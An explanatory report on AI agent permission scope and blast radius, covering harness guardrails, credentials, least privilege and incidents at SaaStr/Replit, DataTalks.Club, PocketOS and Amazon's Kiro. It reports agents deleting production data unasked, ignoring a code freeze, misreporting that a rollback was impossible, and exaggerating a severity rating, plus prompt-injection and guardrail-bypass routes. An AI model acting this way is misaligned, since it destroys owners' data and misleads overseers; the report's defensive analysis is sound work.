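# Permission Scope and Blast Radius in AI Agent Deployments

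## How an AI agent comes to hold power over live systems

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools, such as a shell (a text interface for typing commands to a computer), a database client or a cloud interface. An agent's output can delete a file because a program carries it out, whereas a person decides what to do with a chatbot's text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as the dominant kind today. Products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have millions of users, and they usually run on the developer's machine with the developer's access rights.

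Whoever sets up an agent chooses its permission scope, meaning which operations the agent may perform on which resources. A wider scope lets one wrong command destroy more. It is less obvious whether it also makes wrong commands more common.

### From a request to a changed database

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a phone-number field to a shop's customer records. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools. The model cannot run anything itself, so it emits a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as the shell, and supplies its arguments, such as the command `npm run migrate`. The harness checks the call against its rules, may ask the developer for approval, runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then issues another call. Early calls in this task mostly read files.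 Later ones edit code and run tests, and one near the end runs the migration, a script that changes the structure of the database. A session can include hundreds of these turns.

After the harness approves the migration, the operating system and the database server apply their own checks. The operating system treats the migration as an ordinary process under the developer's account and applies that account's file permissions. When the script logs in to the database and requests a change to the table, the server checks whether that login has the required privileges and, if so, makes the change. Neither system receives the developer's original request, so neither can reject a command for going beyond it.

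Written instructions work at a different point in this chain. A developer can tell the agent never to touch the customer table, and that will shape what the model tries. But Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, as Anthropic, its maker, points out, and text in a prompt does not alter what those rules allow. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* is equally blunt: instructions "aren't enforcement". Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and found instructions that the model had not followed in 56 of them. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context when the harness condensed a long session. (People post about disasters and rarely about uneventful afternoons, so these counts are good evidence of how things go wrong and poor evidence of how often.)

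### Reading, writing and deleting

Reading leaves the original data intact, so the harm it can do is disclosure, which nobody can reverse. Writing changes stored data, and overwriting old contents can lose as much as deleting them. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues classed 44% as harmful writes, 39% as deletions and 17% as leaks of secrets.

Permission systems don't always separate these operations. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, "write" access to a folder includes creating, renaming and deleting the files in it, so a developer who lets the agent edit a project also lets it delete every file in the project. Databases usually have separate permissions for reading, inserting, updating and deleting rows, but the migration needs more than these. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the right to alter a table's structure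 belongs to the table's owner, who can also drop the table.

### Credentials, and the systems they open

A credential is data that proves a right of access, such as a password or a cryptographic key. A token is a credential that a service issues for programs to present in place of a password. Usually, the service accepts a token from anyone who holds it, and the token grants every permission its issuer attached to it, regardless of what the current task requires.

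Agents often have more access than the job needs. Services may offer only coarse permissions, and creating a new token for every task is tedious, so people issue one broad token and reuse it. Agents can also choose overly broad access themselves. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an employee asked for read-only access to billing data. Claude selected a cloud role (a named bundle of permissions) with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it.

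Agents also come across credentials that nobody meant to give them. Developers commonly keep passwords and tokens in a project file named `.env`, where their programs can find them. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists reading that file, and sending its credentials to the matching service, among the actions that Claude Code's automatic checks allow by default. This is useful because plenty of legitimate work needs a login, but it also means that access to a folder can become access to a remote database.

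Settings in the harness do not reduce the access a credential grants, either. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* notes that ChatGPT's controls over connected apps do not change access rights in the connected service. The cloud version of Codex handles secrets more strictly. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that secrets are available while the environment installs its software, and that the system removes them before the agent starts work.

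The credential also helps determine which copy of a system a command will change. Software teams usually keep several. Production is the live system, with real customers and data. Staging is a close imitation for rehearsing changes, and test environments are disposable. The command `npm run migrate` can be the same in all three. An address and a password in a configuration file determine whether it alters a throwaway table or real customer records. If staging and production share a password, only the address determines which one the command changes.

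*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This principle is awkward to apply to agents because the job changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. A request to summarize the issue would require different permissions. A phone app's developer can set its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's permissions have to be worked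 out from each request, and it is easier to grant broad standing permissions instead.

### Three guardrails and their gaps

Harnesses rely mainly on three kinds of guardrail when an agent uses files on a developer's machine.

Rules on built-in tools are the simplest. The harness provides the tools for reading, editing and searching files, so it can check each path and allow the access, refuse it or ask for approval. These rules do not cover the shell, which runs programs that are not part of the harness. If the harness blocks its own tool from opening a file, the agent may still be able to print that file with the shell command `cat`. Zhong and colleagues found this loophole in 77 of their 290 reports.

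Filters on shell commands match the text of a command against patterns. Google's *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for the Gemini CLI agent, gives the example of a rule that denies any command starting with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Such a filter checks only the command's text, but the damage depends on what the command does. A short Python script can delete the same folder without matching the rule, and `npm run migrate` looks equally harmless whether it changes a test database or a live one.

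A sandbox works at a lower level, where the operating system confines a process to certain files and network destinations. Programs that the agent's commands start inherit the same limits, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains for Codex. These limits apply however a command is worded. But a sandbox doesn't protect files inside its boundary, and it often blocks legitimate work such as builds and test suites. Many harnesses therefore let the user approve running a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Network limits matter most for the shop's database. Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so the migration could not reach a remote server without further approval. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says that the sandbox for Copilot, the agent in its code editor, permits outbound connections by default, so a migration inside it could still change the production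 database if it had the password.

The defaults that Zhong and colleagues recorded for six harnesses varied a good deal:

| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside it | Default shell filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 rules | Opt-in |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
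| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 rules | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 rules | Opt-in |

Parts of this table are already out of date. Claude Code began moving to "auto mode" in August 2026, and current versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in this mode on every plan unless a setting overrides it. The agent now edits most files in its working directory without asking, and a second model, the classifier, reviews most other actions in the developer's place. Anthropic lists production migrations and mass deletion in cloud storage among the actions the classifier blocks by default. But the classifier may not recognize `npm run migrate` as a production migration, because the command does not contain the database's address. Claude Code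 also strips tool results, including the contents of files the agent has read, from the requests it sends to the classifier.

Cursor made a similar change a little earlier. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates its "Auto-review" default to May 29, 2026. In this mode, pre-approved calls run at once, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Codex still edits freely inside the workspace and asks the user before going beyond it. It has an automatic reviewer, but the user has to switch it on. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Copilot still starts with manual permissions, and automatic approval of shell commands is "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

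Human approval is being removed because people mostly say yes. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts concern safe commands, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they read plans and click through prompts. Before the switch, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Default settings are therefore only a rough guide to what agents can do on real machines.

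### What a backup can restore

If a bad command gets past every check, recovery depends on backups, which are copies of data from an earlier moment. A backup protects against deletion and corruption as long as whatever destroyed the original could not also destroy the copy. It cannot restore work done since the last copy or undo the leak of a password. Developers often rely on Git, which records the history of a project's files, but Git does not track files outside the project or files the developer has set it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete, although Codex makes that folder read-only by default. Restoring files does not undo a deployment or a change to an outside service.

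Where the outcome was known, Zhong and colleagues judged 31% of cases easy to recover from and 29% recoverable with substantial effort. In the remaining 40%, some or all of the data was permanently lost.

### Risk as three questions

The same wrong command can thus cost a minute or a company's records, depending on the login behind it and the copies kept elsewhere. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick gave a definition of risk that suits this situation in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). To describe a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Written out, a risk is a set of triplets,

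$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\},$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its likelihood and $x_i$ its consequences. For the shop, one scenario is a migration that drops a column from the staging database, and another is the same migration run against production. Kaplan and Garrick warned against simply multiplying likelihood by consequence, because the product makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance.

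The severity-only claim is that permission scope changes the severity of an agent's failures and leaves their frequency about the same. It bears on whether the shop should give its agent the production password. If the claim is right, six quiet months on staging are decent evidence of how often the agent will go wrong in production, but no evidence of how much damage a mistake there would do. Withholding the password would cap the damage, but reducing the number of mistakes would take something else, such as a better model or better tests. If the claim is wrong, the password also affects how often things fail, and the staging record is a weaker guide to production than it seems. Saltzer and Schroeder would not have accepted the claim as it stands, because although they valued least privilege chiefly for limiting the damage from an accident or error, they also expected it to make improper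 uses of privilege less likely.

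## Blast radius: what a single mistake can reach

An agent's blast radius is everything that one mistake can reach before the system requires a new authorization. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives this definition, which covers effects as well as resources, and compromise by an attacker as well as honest mistakes. If the shop's agent runs a bad migration with the production password, the blast radius includes every table that password can alter, even tables the migration never touches.

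According to Jarmak, the blast radius depends on the agent's effective capabilities: its credentials, file permissions and network routes, plus any service that will act on its behalf. Jarmak doesn't count instructions, because an agent told to "never touch production" still has the same password and the same route to the server.

A warning in the prompt may still be worth writing, because an agent that usually follows it will damage production less often. But by definition, prompts don't change the blast radius, which is what a mistake can reach once the agent has made it. This definition doesn't settle whether a wide radius also makes mistakes more common, so it isn't evidence that the radius affects only their severity.

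The blast radius depends heavily on what counts as a new authorization. If a person has to approve each deletion, deletions stay outside the radius until the person approves one. But if the cloud account lets the agent take on an administrator role on request, without anyone's approval, the administrator's powers are inside the radius from the start. Approval prompts that users nearly always accept meet the definition of a new authorization, but a worst-case estimate should still include the actions behind them.

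### Scope, autonomy, attack surface and severity

Permission scope covers only what someone granted on purpose. If a developer gives the agent a staging login and forgets that the project folder contains the production password, the blast radius includes production even though the developer meant to grant access only to staging.

Autonomy is the freedom an agent has to decide how to pursue a goal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes it from the agent's "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. An agent that chooses which files to read while diagnosing a fault has plenty of autonomy, but its blast radius is modest if it can't write to any of them. A production migration has a large blast radius even when the agent follows a fixed checklist and so has little autonomy.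 Requiring human approval reduces both autonomy and blast radius.

Jarmak distinguishes blast radius, which is what the agent could reach, from attack surface, which is what could reach the agent. An agent that summarizes web pages inside a disposable container has a large attack surface because any page may contain hostile instructions, but a hijacked agent could do little damage there. The migration agent may read only the shop's own code and still be able to destroy the customer table.

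Severity is the size of the loss a mistake actually causes. If two agents hold the same production password, and one drops an unused column while the other drops the customer table, the mistakes differ in severity but the agents have the same blast radius. The radius limits how bad a mistake could be but does not predict how bad the next one will be.

IMDA's framework lists read or write access and reversibility among the factors that affect impact, and autonomy and task complexity among those that affect likelihood. Access to external systems appears in both lists. It gives the agent more to leak or disrupt, and exposes the agent to content that could hijack it. The lists are based on expert judgment rather than measurement, but they identify one kind of access that plausibly affects the frequency of harm as well as its severity.

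### Why agents can do more than anyone granted

Computer scientists have long separated permission from authority. Karp (2026) gave an example on a mailing list: if you have permission only to invoke a service, but that service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make the update. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) traces the two notions to Mark Miller's thesis and proposes formal definitions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It defines effective authority as the set of operation-resource pairs that an agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server.

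Stored tokens are the most familiar reason a mistake can reach more than the grant covers. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to a user's GitHub account with an older type of access token. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. With that token, however, the agent has roughly 40 tools, including 16 with write access, and they work on any repository open to the user. A newer, fine-grained token could limit the agent to reading that one repository, but the user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which would require write access.

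Inherited privileges have a similar effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that every component of a local agent such as OpenClaw runs with the full privileges of whoever launched it. For example, a fault in the module that loads add-ons can affect everything the user can. Tool servers on the user's machine raise the same problem. *Security Best practices* (2025) for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends warning users that these servers have the same privileges as the program that starts them.

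Agents may also be able to obtain authority that they do not yet hold. In Jarmak's example, an agent that cannot delete a database snapshot directly may still be able to assume a backup administrator's role or edit the policy that determines who can delete snapshots. An inventory of the agent's tools would not show either route.

Services that act on request are harder to spot. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler let each user name a file for debugging output. According to a University of Texas lecture of the same name, it also had permission to write to the system's billing file. A user without that permission could still name the billing file as the debugging file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, not the user's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

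With an agent, the user only has to ask. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. If $R$ is the set of allowed accesses, the danger exists whenever

$$(\text{employee}, \text{HR database}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{HR database}) \in R.$$

An agent that answers has lent the employee its own authority.

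Even a careful administrator can give an agent more access than its task requires. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, observes that organizations grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, while the tasks they assign change hourly. For example, a service account for building software can cancel any job in a project, even when the agent's ticket covers a single pipeline. Kanchi concludes that matching permissions to individual tasks is not achievable at scale. Parkinson and colleagues are more hopeful and propose granting extra authority for short periods, but so far they have only a design and a worked example, and no trial.

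### The radius as a graph

Suppose the shop's developer has given the agent a staging token. The project's `.env` file also contains a production token, which the hosting company issued for the whole production account and which therefore covers the backup store. Five arrows describe the situation:

```
agent            --> staging token
agent            --> production token
staging token    --> staging database
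production token --> production database
production token --> backup store
```

An arrow into a token means that the agent can use it, and an arrow out of a token means that its holder can read, change or delete the resource without fresh approval. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, describes approaches that measure impact as the set of resources a subject can access in such a graph. Recording the operation as well gives a more useful definition for an agent $a$:

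$$BR(a) = \{(o, r) : \text{some path from } a \text{ to } r \text{ allows operation } o \text{ with no new authorization}\}.$$

The developer meant to grant one database. The agent can delete that database, the production database and the backups. Removing a single arrow changes the list:

| Arrow removed | What the agent can delete | What survives the worst mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | Staging database, production database, backup store | None of the three |
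| Production token to backup store | Staging database, production database | The backups |
| Agent to production token | Staging database | The production database and its backups |

Removing one path to a resource reduces the blast radius only if no other path leads there. If the production token is also in the shell's command history, deleting it from `.env` leaves the blast radius unchanged.

The production database and the backup store start out in the same failure domain, a set of resources that a single fault or credential can destroy together. Which resources share a domain depends on the fault. If the database and backup store are on different machines, a broken disk will destroy only one of them, and an architecture diagram will probably show them separately. But even then a misused token can destroy both, as happened in the PocketOS deletion of spring 2026.

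Delegation between agents adds more paths. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the maximal radius never grows along a chain of delegation, provided each hand-off narrows the scope or leaves it unchanged. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how that condition can fail. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent forwards the instruction to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the payment. In graph terms, the finance agent is another service that acts on request, with an arrow to the company's money.

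### Parts that can be assessed

Counting the resources an agent can reach is the easiest part of measuring blast radius, but the count can mislead. A staging database with 200 tables of invented customers adds more to the count than the one table of real customers, where a mistake would do more harm.

The kind of operation matters more. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting reading at 1, writing at 3, and administering at 9, where administering means changing settings or other people's access. They offer the weights for ranking an agent's options and say the result does not estimate loss. Still, there is good reason to treat administration separately, because an agent that can edit access policies can add arrows to the graph, so its blast radius includes whatever it could grant itself.

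*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by reversibility. Actions in the first class change nothing. Those in the second can be undone exactly, as when an agent adds an empty column and can then remove it. Those in the third can only be compensated for at a cost, as when a shop refunds a customer it charged twice. Those in the fourth, such as leaking customers' addresses, cannot be compensated for.

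The class depends on the surroundings as well as the action. The shop can recover from a dropped customer table at some cost, unless the same token can also delete the backup. Access to the backup store adds one resource to the count and also makes losing the table worse, so counting resources one by one understates the blast radius.

People can misjudge reversibility. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, because the company considers them fully reversible. Access requests may not belong in that group, because revoking access that the agent granted in error doesn't take back anything the recipient has already read.

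The faster an agent does damage, the less of it a person can prevent. An agent that deletes customer records one at a time, at 50 per second, takes 200 seconds to delete 10,000 of them, so someone who stops it after a minute saves 7,000. If the agent drops the whole table with a single command, no one has time to intervene.

The last part is how many people and systems depend on a resource. In Kanchi's simulation, two agents each manage a security incident and compete for one escalation slot, which goes to the incident with the higher severity rating. An agent can make the other incident miss its deadline by exaggerating the rating of its own incident, which involves editing only its own record. Two enforcement tools that blocked every attempt to alter the other agent's incident did not detect this. This supports Jarmak's decision to count effects as well as resources.

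For the shop, scoring these parts separately seems wiser than merging them into one number, since a leaked address list and an hour of downtime call for different precautions. *Bounded Agents* gives each resource a single number between 0 and 1. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) measures the loss that remains after all available recovery, and allows several numbers where money, data loss, availability and legal exposure have no common unit.

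### Read-only access

Jarmak notes that a read-only agent can still disclose secrets, because anything it reads may leave through its output. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack needed access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The danger comes from the combination, so inspecting each permission separately would not reveal it. That agent had write access, but an agent that can only read files and make web requests could leak the same data.

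Read access can also lead to write access, as when an agent finds a database password in a folder it can only read. Revoking access to the folder afterwards does not remove the password from the agent's context, so Parkinson and colleagues treat exposure to sensitive data as lasting until the session ends and the system discards the context.

The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting agents with "low-risk discovery/read operations", which is sensible only if the material they can read contains no secrets. Even narrow permissions may not be enough once an agent has to read something sensitive. Christodorescu and colleagues present a case study of an attack that leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin. They attribute the leak to both a failure of least privilege and insecure information flow, meaning poor control over where data may go after an agent has read it.

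Agents can also have too little read access. Jarmak cites one organization's account of a year of agent deployments, in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from an incomplete view of the system. The account is self-reported and includes no error rates. If it is right, less access can lead to more mistakes, contrary to the claim that access affects only their severity.

### A repository that deploys itself

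Now suppose the agent can write to the shop's code repository and nothing else. Many teams connect the repository to a pipeline, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases each change. The agent pushes a faulty migration, and the pipeline runs it against production with a credential the agent has never seen. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) notes more generally that one agent workflow can extend from files and shell commands, through a repository, to effects in the cloud.

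Under Jarmak's definition, production is inside this agent's blast radius if the pipeline deploys every push, but outside it if a person must approve the change first, because that approval is a new authorization. The agent's own permissions are the same in both cases, so reviewing them alone does not show whether production is inside the radius.

Kanchi cites a case from the Cline project, where an agent that sorted incoming issues shared credentials with the release pipeline. An attacker compromised the agent through planted instructions, which led to an unauthorized package release affecting a tool with millions of users.

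### Small permitted actions that add up

Some losses happen without any single large mistake. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. A warning of rising prices then made all of them more likely to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. No check on individual orders could have caught the problem. With a thousand agents, the total was 48 times the limit. Part of that increase comes from the simulation's design, which added agents without raising the limit, and ten agents stayed within it.

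Applying the definition to one agent at a time gives fifty modest blast radii, none of which accounts for the loss. The definition works better if the "mistake" is the agents' shared reaction to the warning and the radius covers everything that all the company's agents can do in response. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also warns of actions that are individually safe but collectively dangerous, and lists budget caps among the limits that should contain them.

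*Bounded Agents* writes a cumulative limit into the radius itself:

$$BR_{\max}(p) = R(S(p)) \cap \{r : \mathrm{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p) - \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p)\}.$$

Here $R(S(p))$ is the set of resources within agent $p$'s scope, $\mathrm{blast}(r)$ is the score of resource $r$, and the difference on the right is the agent's unused budget. Suppose 0.3 of the budget remains and three databases score 0.2 each. The agent can reach any of the three, but acting on one leaves 0.1, which puts the other two out of reach.

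When a limit is checked also matters. In the purchasing simulation, checking a budget shared by all the company's agents before each order kept every run within the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. Total losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker registered them instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when it registered them fifty time steps late.

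## Publicized cases of agents deleting data

Most of the publicized cases involve one agent, one or two commands, and a database or folder that somebody needed. Like the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, they are poor evidence of how often agents go wrong, but they are better evidence of how severe the damage can be. Several owners described what their agent did, what it had access to and what data they recovered, which is enough to consider how much damage the same error would have done with narrower access.

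### SaaStr's database, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community he runs for people in the business-software industry. He was using Replit, a platform where users describe an app in plain language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. SaaStr puts the effort at nine days and more than 100 hours. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran some database queries, got empty results, and then issued commands that wiped the live database.

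It is unclear why the agent deleted the data. When Lemkin asked, it produced an explanation about panicking at the empty results, which Fortune (2025) and others repeated. But a model generates such explanations after the fact, and they may not match what caused the commands. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

The agent could reach live data because Replit then used a single database for both development and production, which Lemkin's team had not realized. The agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

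Lemkin recovered all of the data by hand, although the agent's output wrongly stated that a rollback would not work and that the agent had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. If Lemkin had believed this output, he might have given up on data that he could still restore, and permissions would not have prevented that.

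Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The Stack is scornful of the affair and calls "production" a grand word for a quickly made pet project, which is a fair point about how much was at stake.

Within days, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and production. With that setup, the same commands would have emptied a test database, and Lemkin would have lost only the time it took to refill it. The agent would still have ignored the freeze. Lemkin seems to agree. He told Fortune that even with what he knows now "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the agent's statement about the lost data.

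### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), written under the name alexeyondata, he describes how Claude Code destroyed the system that held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

The accident depended on how Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description, tracks what it has already built. It records this in a "state file". If the file is missing, Terraform operates as if nothing exists yet. Running `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the file lists.

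Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on the evening of February 26. He had a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. This is how the next hour went:

1. Claude Code ran Terraform, which found no state file and started building a second copy of infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them.
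2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer, and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

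The command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers that distributed traffic between them. It also removed the database's automated snapshots. Grigorev had assumed that these would protect against data loss, but a single failure could destroy both the database and its snapshots.

Grigorev then paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which raised his cloud bill by about 10%. AWS staff found a snapshot that did not appear in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that without the snapshot, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost. This account rests on his word, but he accepts the blame in it, writing, "This incident was my fault."

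The agent might have had less to destroy in either of two ways, and they lead to different conclusions. First, if its AWS login had been unable to delete databases, `terraform destroy` would still have removed the servers and load balancers, which Grigorev rebuilt fairly quickly that night, but it would have failed to delete the database. The agent would have made the same error but done much less damage, as we would expect if the severity-only claim were true.

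Claude had recommended keeping the new website in a separate Terraform setup, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A new setup would have had no earlier state file to lose, so Terraform would have been right to build everything from scratch. There would probably have been no duplicates to clean up, and the agent would have had no reason to run `terraform destroy`. Separating the two systems would have made the error less likely as well as less damaging. This has more to do with how Grigorev organized his infrastructure than with the agent's permissions, but people often narrow an agent's reach by separating systems, so those who make the severity-only claim can't assume that doing so leaves the error rate unchanged.

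### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. About a day after the company lost its production data, its founder, Crane, wrote a long and angry account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database.

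When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. Crane treats this reply as a confession. The reply deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's story about panic, but the deletion request itself is not in doubt, because Railway published the same command.

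#### What the token could do

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it also gave its holder authority over everything in the Railway account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation. The company kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

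The method of deletion mattered as much as the token. If someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the user could cancel the deletion. Deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and Railway knew this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee said so to another customer who had asked about a volume deleted on April 13. When Crane reported the PocketOS deletion eleven days later, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

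#### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup, so every reservation and account created since then was missing. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the lost reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

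The deletion happened on April 24, since Crane places it on a Friday afternoon and calls April 23 "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also gives that date, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, is dated April 27.

The accounts also differ on how much data was recovered, mostly because they were written at different times. Crane's long post predates the recovery. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, lists "significant data loss". On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), stated that the customer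 was back with "all their data". Since the founder and the host both reported a recovery, PocketOS probably lost few or no records permanently. It still lost a weekend to the incident, and its customers did a good deal of emergency work by hand.

Abdelwahab explains that the API call had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He does not specify which copy Railway used for PocketOS. Other customers can't count on the same recovery. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026), docrocket-mad, who had also wiped a production database, cited Railway's statement and had to ask the company to escalate the request instead of closing it.

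#### The same request with a narrower token

If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the request and PocketOS would have lost no data. If the token had covered only the staging environment, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume. If the API had delayed deletions by 48 hours, as the dashboard did and as the API has since that week, Crane could have undone the deletion.

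It is less clear whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed, including one for a single project and even a single environment, though he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may have a point, because the project token Abdelwahab describes limits where its holder can act, while Crane wanted to limit which operations it could perform. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, so an environment limit might not have protected the production volume.

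By Crane's account, the agent settled on deletion first and went looking for a token afterwards. This order of events favors the severity-only claim, since the broad token can't have prompted an idea that came before it. (It may have mattered later, if a failed request would have made the agent stop and ask.)

### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

In each of these three cases, the owner reported what happened. The account of how Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, behaved comes from unnamed employees, and Amazon disputes what it means.

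According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro's actions had led to a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

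Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It confirmed that a December interruption had affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured a role, and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

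The outage and the excessive access are therefore confirmed. The claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment comes from the newspaper's sources, and Amazon's statement neither describes nor denies it. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. This makes the two versions easier to reconcile.

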